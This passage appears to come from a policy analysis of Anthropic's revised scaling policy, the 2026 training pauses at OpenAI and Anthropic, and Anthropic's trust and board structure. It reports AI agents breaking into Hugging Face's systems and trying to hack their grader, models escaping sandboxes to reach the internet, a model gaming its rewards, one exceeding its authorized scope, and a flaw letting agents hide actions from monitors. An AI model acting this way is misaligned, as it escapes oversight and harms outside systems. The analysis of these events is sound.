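Another part of the policy makes the ratchet looser than it looks. The ratchet appears in a table that, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments Anthropic makes elsewhere. In the section on Risk Reports, the company undertakes either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy departures, usually in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This could mean that Anthropic may weaken a safeguard if it reports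 doing so, or the ratchet could override this general commitment because it is more specific. A court would choose between these readings if the policy were a contract, but the policy gives the job of interpreting it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, so the company keeps the power that Hobbes's sovereign kept by appointing the judges.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first arises when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second arises when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model,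 or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge this, and delay until it does.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all expect to have a highly capable model within months, and only one rival has strong safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are safe. The company gave a similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the gap is deliberate. The rewrite also changed what happens when the company is unsure. Under version 2.2, it had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was below a threshold. Now it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it will often lack the information to judge them.

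A third promise about competitors requires less. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". One goal in the first Roadmap was to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for misconduct by staff or by AI systems. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try to avoid lowering one simply because it cannot reach it. It keeps old Roadmaps online, so readers can see what has changed. By April 2026, Anthropic had reached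 two of its goals. One was to launch research projects on unconventional forms of security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Starting a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so reaching this goal is weak evidence of how the company will treat the harder ones.

Anthropic must explain its decisions in Risk Reports, which must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But it could publish a report concluding that the risk was high and still continue, provided that the board and the trust approved.

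### Who would notice a breach, and what it would cost

Employees are probably the policy's best enforcers, and they see more than outsiders do. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate or use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Less than five months later, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said this was because it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. The same amendment requires it to disclose, at least in general terms, every redaction in the published report.

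About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four failures to follow it to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some specified test tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin.

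Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. In three cases, its response included changing the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about test tasks, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet measure one reliably. In the fourth, it began tracking the problem better. The company deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders might never have discovered, and a rule that nobody can follow should change. But it faced no penalty beyond any embarrassment from the disclosure, and it could remove the standard it had failed to meet.

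### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky began to spend much of his time advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after it appeared, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then spent about a year pushing for the rewrite, so his account of it is well informed but not neutral.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Stopping them takes work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers have to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Others have to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers block, decide who deserves an exemption, and make sure that firms reselling the models run the same safeguards. He thinks the teams did this work because everyone knew it was a public goal with the leadership's support. He is less sure that the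 goal deserved so much effort.

The results for security were more mixed. The policy encouraged the company to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it more secure in general.

People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the levels above ASL-3, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of that within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic supports part of this by citing a report from the research organization RAND, which found that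 the highest of its security standards could not currently be met, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

According to Karnofsky, these distant targets did not make anyone work harder. Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, in which people will probably run faster if they are trying to beat their own record than if they are trying to beat the world record.

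He also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good, because some competitors would see it as an opportunity. It might not worry governments either. There may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and a pause during that period could look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

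What Anthropic stood to lose from a pause also affected how it assessed its own models. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it was about to become too burdensome to follow and then used the escape clause. Karnofsky argues that staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans in the meantime, and that other developers would have learned that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy early and explain why.

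He admits that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. Nothing in the new policy ensures that a Risk Report is any good. He expects pressure to come from readers who compare different companies' reports. That pressure depends on other companies publishing reports and on enough people caring how they compare.

### What GovAI's reviewers accepted and rejected

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, say so openly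 and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have been expensive. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies the release. They also understand why some people now trust Anthropic's other promises less.

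They also criticize Anthropic for not committing instead to a minimum level of staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Karnofsky's objection to unreachable targets does not apply to either commitment, since the company could do both immediately. These commitments would not have been much harder to remove than the pause, but trying to remove them would have been more embarrassing, because Anthropic could not have claimed that they were impossible to meet.

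Williams and Freund also worry about imitation. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Companies that copied the promises may also copy their removal, without adding the new reports. Karnofsky is less concerned, because he does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, little is lost when companies admit it. But he is predicting how companies will behave under pressure, and commitments are partly meant to change that behaviour.

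The two sides partly agree about regulation. Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is competition between developers, Anthropic should push harder for rules that apply to all of them. Karnofsky agrees that governments cannot leave the matter to companies, and hopes the rewrite will make this clearer to governments. He accepts that they might instead conclude that the companies' statements about safety mean little.

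### When the company judges its own trigger

Karnofsky's point about pressure applies to any limit where the party it binds also judges whether it has been triggered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must add safeguards costing 10 if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. It could stretch the evidence to avoid that finding, but it would expect to lose 20 through complaints from staff and criticism from outsiders, so it admits that the model has crossed the threshold.

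Now suppose that the same finding would require a pause costing 100. The company would save 80 by stretching the evidence, so it stretches it. The stricter rule has produced a less honest assessment and no pause. If the tests were so clear that denying the result would cost 150, the company would admit the result. The pressure to stretch the evidence therefore does most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic has often been in that position, since it reports that some of its models clearly approached thresholds without clearly passing them.

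Test results can be biased without anyone lying. Staff may ask for another test when a result is unwelcome but accept a welcome one straight away. Each decision can look reasonable, and an outsider who saw only the final report would have trouble finding the bias.

The public record fits this account but is a weak test of it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the risk from biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which it later described as affordable. It faced a similar question in February 2026 about the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written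 case that the company had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

In both cases, the company acted cautiously when caution required fairly little sacrifice. We do not know what it would have done at a threshold that required a long pause, because it rewrote the policy before reaching one. The evidence that the pressure was severe is mainly Karnofsky's testimony. This deserves some weight because it does not flatter his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted to make.

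A developer can reduce the pressure in two ways. It can make the consequences of an honest finding less painful, as Anthropic did, or it can keep the consequences and let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. An independent judge would lose nothing from a pause and would have less reason to stretch the evidence. Williams and Freund's three options do not include an independent judge. This option would not satisfy Karnofsky, though, because it would make a pause more likely, and he thinks a pause by one company would usually be a mistake. The argument from pressure is therefore a reason to change either the rule or the judge. To justify dropping the rule, Anthropic also needs the claim that a unilateral pause would do little good.

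Under the current policy, Anthropic still judges whether a model crosses a threshold, and it also writes the threshold's definition. About two weeks after the decision on Claude Opus 4.6, Version 3.0 dropped the threshold concerning an entry-level researcher and used a single threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund note that the company previously used this definition for the higher of its two thresholds. Anthropic no longer promises the written case that the lower threshold required, although Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

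Readers soon noticed that the new definition was unclear. It could refer to the overall speed of AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and productivity might double without doubling the speed of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the speed of progress, which is harder to double.

Version 3.4 amended the definition of the required acceleration so that it counts only if the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose that AI normally improves ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power that would produce the same gain without better methods. At double the rate of progress, it would make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but that AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have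 been, but this does not count as the required acceleration because the overall pace has not risen.

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically, and that this point has proved difficult to define. That seems reasonable, and the current text is not more lenient in every respect. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, even if progress does not speed up. The causal test for an acceleration requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

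The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another in May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model had to be able to give significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the weapons need only be comparably destructive to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists.

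Each of these changes may have improved the policy, but outsiders can't reliably tell whether the company changed a definition to improve it or because a model was getting close to meeting it. The definition of a highly capable model is especially important because both remaining promises to delay depend on it, as does the only outside review of a Risk Report that the policy requires without a request from the trust. Anthropic must commission this review if it concludes that a model is highly capable and the published Risk Report leaves out important information. If it wrongly concludes that the model falls short of the definition, it never has to show the full report to the reviewers who might have noticed the mistake.

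## What developers did when limits were reached in 2026

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. Critical is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and one of the company's own triggers. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

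On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI went further and designated Astra as its first Critical model. By then it had stronger evidence. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results left little room for interpretation, so OpenAI deserves more credit for speaking up in August, when it could have kept quiet and asked for more tests.

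A Critical designation requires stronger safeguards during a model's development and before its release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on these safeguards. It then announced in a single post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Most users would get a model with tight limits on cyber work. A small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to people who defend computer systems.

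The framework permits release if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI alone decides whether they do. In OpenAI's trials, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, though separate classifiers provide a further safeguard. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is sufficient.

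It is unclear which OpenAI staff were in a position to give that opinion. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over the group that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the group in July, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists. Either way, the assessors work for OpenAI, which can reorganize them when it likes.

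OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework during these weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August and put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it relied on the framework and did not mention a new version. It does not appear to have published one by early November.

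The monitoring and the delay had drawbacks, but they did not obviously hurt OpenAI's market position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share offering, lists Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter.

### OpenAI's two pauses in training

A security incident also caused part of the delay to Astra. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, restrict their network access and expand its monitoring.

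Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls, but OpenAI held back its larger runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

It is hard to say how much of this the written rule caused. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the pause to both the break-in and the suspicion that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so it may have prolonged a pause that the break-in started.

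A smaller failure set off the second pause. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company contained the incident, stopped training its most capable models, and then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, or sandboxes. Some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of agents that escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

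OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed both training and internal use of the models on 1 October. It cited the repairs, the testing, and better systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also said its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading the monitors. This standard is modest because it allows for routes that take some effort to exploit. It may still be sensible, since a company that waited for a perfect sandbox might never resume training.

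OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

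OpenAI also held back a finished or nearly finished product. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorized it to do. The reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than a new capability that had crossed a threshold. OpenAI made this decision too, and can reverse it.

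### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests, because an outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

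In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

Halting the evaluations removed a real danger, because the models run without their usual cyber safeguards in these tests. But while the halt lasted, Anthropic had less evidence from outside testers about what a model can do, and it could continue much of its other work.

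Anthropic resumed once it had built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to follow a set of practices, such as checking before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

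Anthropic stopped because it thought it should, and it does not cite the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for any of this. The policy's two remaining promises to delay depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors, so they do not obviously cover a model that attacks strangers' computers during a test.

Anthropic had also interrupted its own work earlier in the year, before anyone outside the company was complaining about these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because staff were creating them faster than they could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers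 to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

These were real sacrifices, if Anthropic's account is accurate, though some were also good engineering. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and a company whose weights are stolen loses its main asset. The effort did not prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, and it suspects that such gaps contributed to the incidents.

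### The step Anthropic took alone

By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. In September, the company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

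His first reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

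Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company should give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries should then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei made the limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies, and he notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

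This division follows from Anthropic's earlier argument against pausing alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company also tells prospective investors that it will host evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he promised to bring in evaluators with similar access. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Trump's rejection left the steps that need governments in doubt.

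Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, apparently as evidence that voluntary delays were enough.

### What the evaluators may do

A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. It said it uses outside evaluators because it cannot publish some safety-relevant information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine this information privately and publish their conclusions.

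CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

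Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

The reported terms cover what METR may see and publish, but none lets METR stop a training run or block a release. Amodei's description of the job does not include such a power either. Anthropic also chose its evaluators and, unless a contract prevents it, can presumably dismiss them.

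The six reviewers could still affect how the company judges its own triggers, because informed people with a right to publish are harder to fool than readers of a finished report. Their effect depends on the details of their access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

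OpenAI's progress on its own pledge is harder to judge. METR and Redwood examined its internal systems and published unwelcome findings. But their review was a pilot, not the work of a permanent team, and OpenAI restarted training before they had confirmed its repairs.

### Restraint without a binding rule

These events give Zuckerberg's position some support. No court or regulator ordered the pauses, and as far as the public record shows, no contract required them. The developers also acted on dangers that their written limits described poorly or not at all, which fits Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments. A rule about capability thresholds might not have helped when a model of familiar ability got through a badly configured network.

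The timing tells against such an optimistic view.

| Restraint | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on training environments | Faults that staff had found | About a month |
| OpenAI's first training pause | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for large runs |
| Delay to Astra | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations | Unauthorized access to real systems | Over by 31 August |
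| Anthropic's pause in riskier training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI's second training pause | A model's unauthorized internet access | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No end date reported |

Four of the seven followed an incident in which models gained access they should not have had. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Continuing unchanged after such an incident is also expensive, because another escape could bring lawsuits, lost customers and angry legislators. A short pause may have been cheaper, even for a company that cared only about profit.

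The pauses with known end dates were also brief. An interruption of 11 days or a few weeks slows a developer down, but it probably does not decide a race. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the companies stopped when they had relatively little to gain by continuing and little to lose by stopping. We cannot infer from this what they would do if a pause had to last a year. The known cases are also a selective sample, because a company that stops training may announce it, but one that sees a worrying result and carries on has no reason to tell anyone.

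Anthropic's conduct in the spring is the best evidence that developers will restrain themselves without an incident or a public scandal. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra might become better evidence. If OpenAI keeps the model off the market while competitors overtake it, it will have accepted a loss that no brief pause in training caused. If a slightly altered version appears a few months later, outsiders will need to know whether OpenAI fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

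These episodes show that developers sometimes stop without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that binding rules are unnecessary, because such rules matter most when a developer wants to continue, and these developers had decided to stop. Each developer also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, also proposes legislation rather than relying on voluntary restraint. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would recognize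 that situation and then act on it. The promise has no defined trigger, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the condition had been met when its own future was at stake.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, Amodei is asking legislators to limit something his company tells investors it needs to do.

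## Special shares and trusts at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company's value that day at about $2 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei used the occasion to promise that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

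A pledge like this depends on the chief executive continuing to choose it. Anthropic also has an arrangement that depends less on what its chief executive wants. Its charter gives special shares to a trust and to the founders, and the holders of these shares largely decide who sits on the board.

### From a share to a decision about a model

Special shares limit a company only indirectly. The charter creates a class of shares with the right to elect certain directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this class, which elects most of the board. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him, and he and his staff decide which models to train and release.

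Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is too dangerous. They can ask the directors to stop the release. If the directors refuse, the trustees can dismiss some of them, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. If the chief executive then resists, the board has to find a new one. This could take months. The threat of dismissal might work faster, because people who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to listen right away, but they have to believe that the trustees would carry it out.

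The trustees may leave a right unused. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, reports that the trust could elect three of the five directors from November 2024. Yet Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees formed a majority until 14 April 2026, about seventeen months later.

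The directors may also disagree with the trustees who chose them. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had appointed a majority of the board. The prospectus for the listing does not give the trust that power either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

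A majority of directors may not be enough for every decision. Under the charter as it stood in March 2025, an agreement with investors could require some decisions to be approved by either the investors' own director or at least 61 per cent of the board. The trust's three appointees made up only 60 per cent of a five-member board, so they would have been one vote short. This clause applied only while the investors could elect a director, and it probably lapsed with the listing.

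A board that dismisses its chief executive may have to take him back, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 after five days of pressure from staff and investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen there, and he said it could not. His answer is less reassuring to anyone who wants a board that can stop its chief executive than to a customer who wants a stable supplier.

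### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

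The duty mostly gives directors of a public benefit corporation freedom to decide how much weight to give considerations other than profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors' duty to stockholders would have obliged them to sell even if they had thought him unfit to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, point out that Delaware also permits such a board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors.

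The duty to balance interests does not set a ceiling. Suppose that delaying a model would cost $5 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A board could meet the duty by delaying, or by considering the danger and releasing the model anyway. The statute protects either decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested.

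Only stockholders can sue over this duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold from 2 per cent, worth about $22 billion at the offer price of $83, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. A pension fund or a well-paid employee could now sue, but would still have to show that the board's decision fell outside the statute's wide protection.

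Someone harmed by a model cannot use this route unless they own enough stock. On a plain reading, the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot use it either, because it holds only one share, which it cannot sell. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

The purpose can also change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic later replaced the 2021 charter's phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Under Delaware law, a company can give up its status as a public benefit corporation if the board and an ordinary majority of the voting stock agree, unless its charter sets a stricter requirement.

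### The trust that Anthropic announced in 2023

Anthropic created the trust because it thought a duty without accountability was not enough. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it causes them, but the general public has no contract with it. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. So Anthropic gave the trust's five trustees a new class of shares, Class T, making them what it called a different kind of stockholder.

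The trust was to have the power to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The trust also had a right to advance notice of some major decisions, including five days' warning before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes.

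*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the trust's internal rules, which the three helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint anyone. They can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer data.

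The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can take a trustee to court, as those of an ordinary trust can. Morley and colleagues report that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough. The trust's purpose mentions humanity, but this does not give members of the public standing to sue.

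AI Lab Watch worried that this right of enforcement might let stockholders subvert the trust. That worry may be excessive, since enforcing a trust normally means making the trustees follow its terms, not rewriting them. The more likely problem is that the trustees will do too little, and the only parties entitled to object are the company they are supposed to oversee and that company's investors.

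Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The first five included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. By October 2026, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, remained of the five. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty.

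Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Judging by the trustees' careers, he is right. They can take expert advice, and people of their standing may find it easier to defy a chief executive. But if Anthropic's safety staff and its leaders disagreed about a model, the trustees would probably have to rely on others to judge who was right.

### The stockholders' failsafe

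Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also created what it called a failsafe, which allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the thresholds. AI Lab Watch found them in the charter, which provided two ways to make such changes, both of which became harder in November 2025.

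| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
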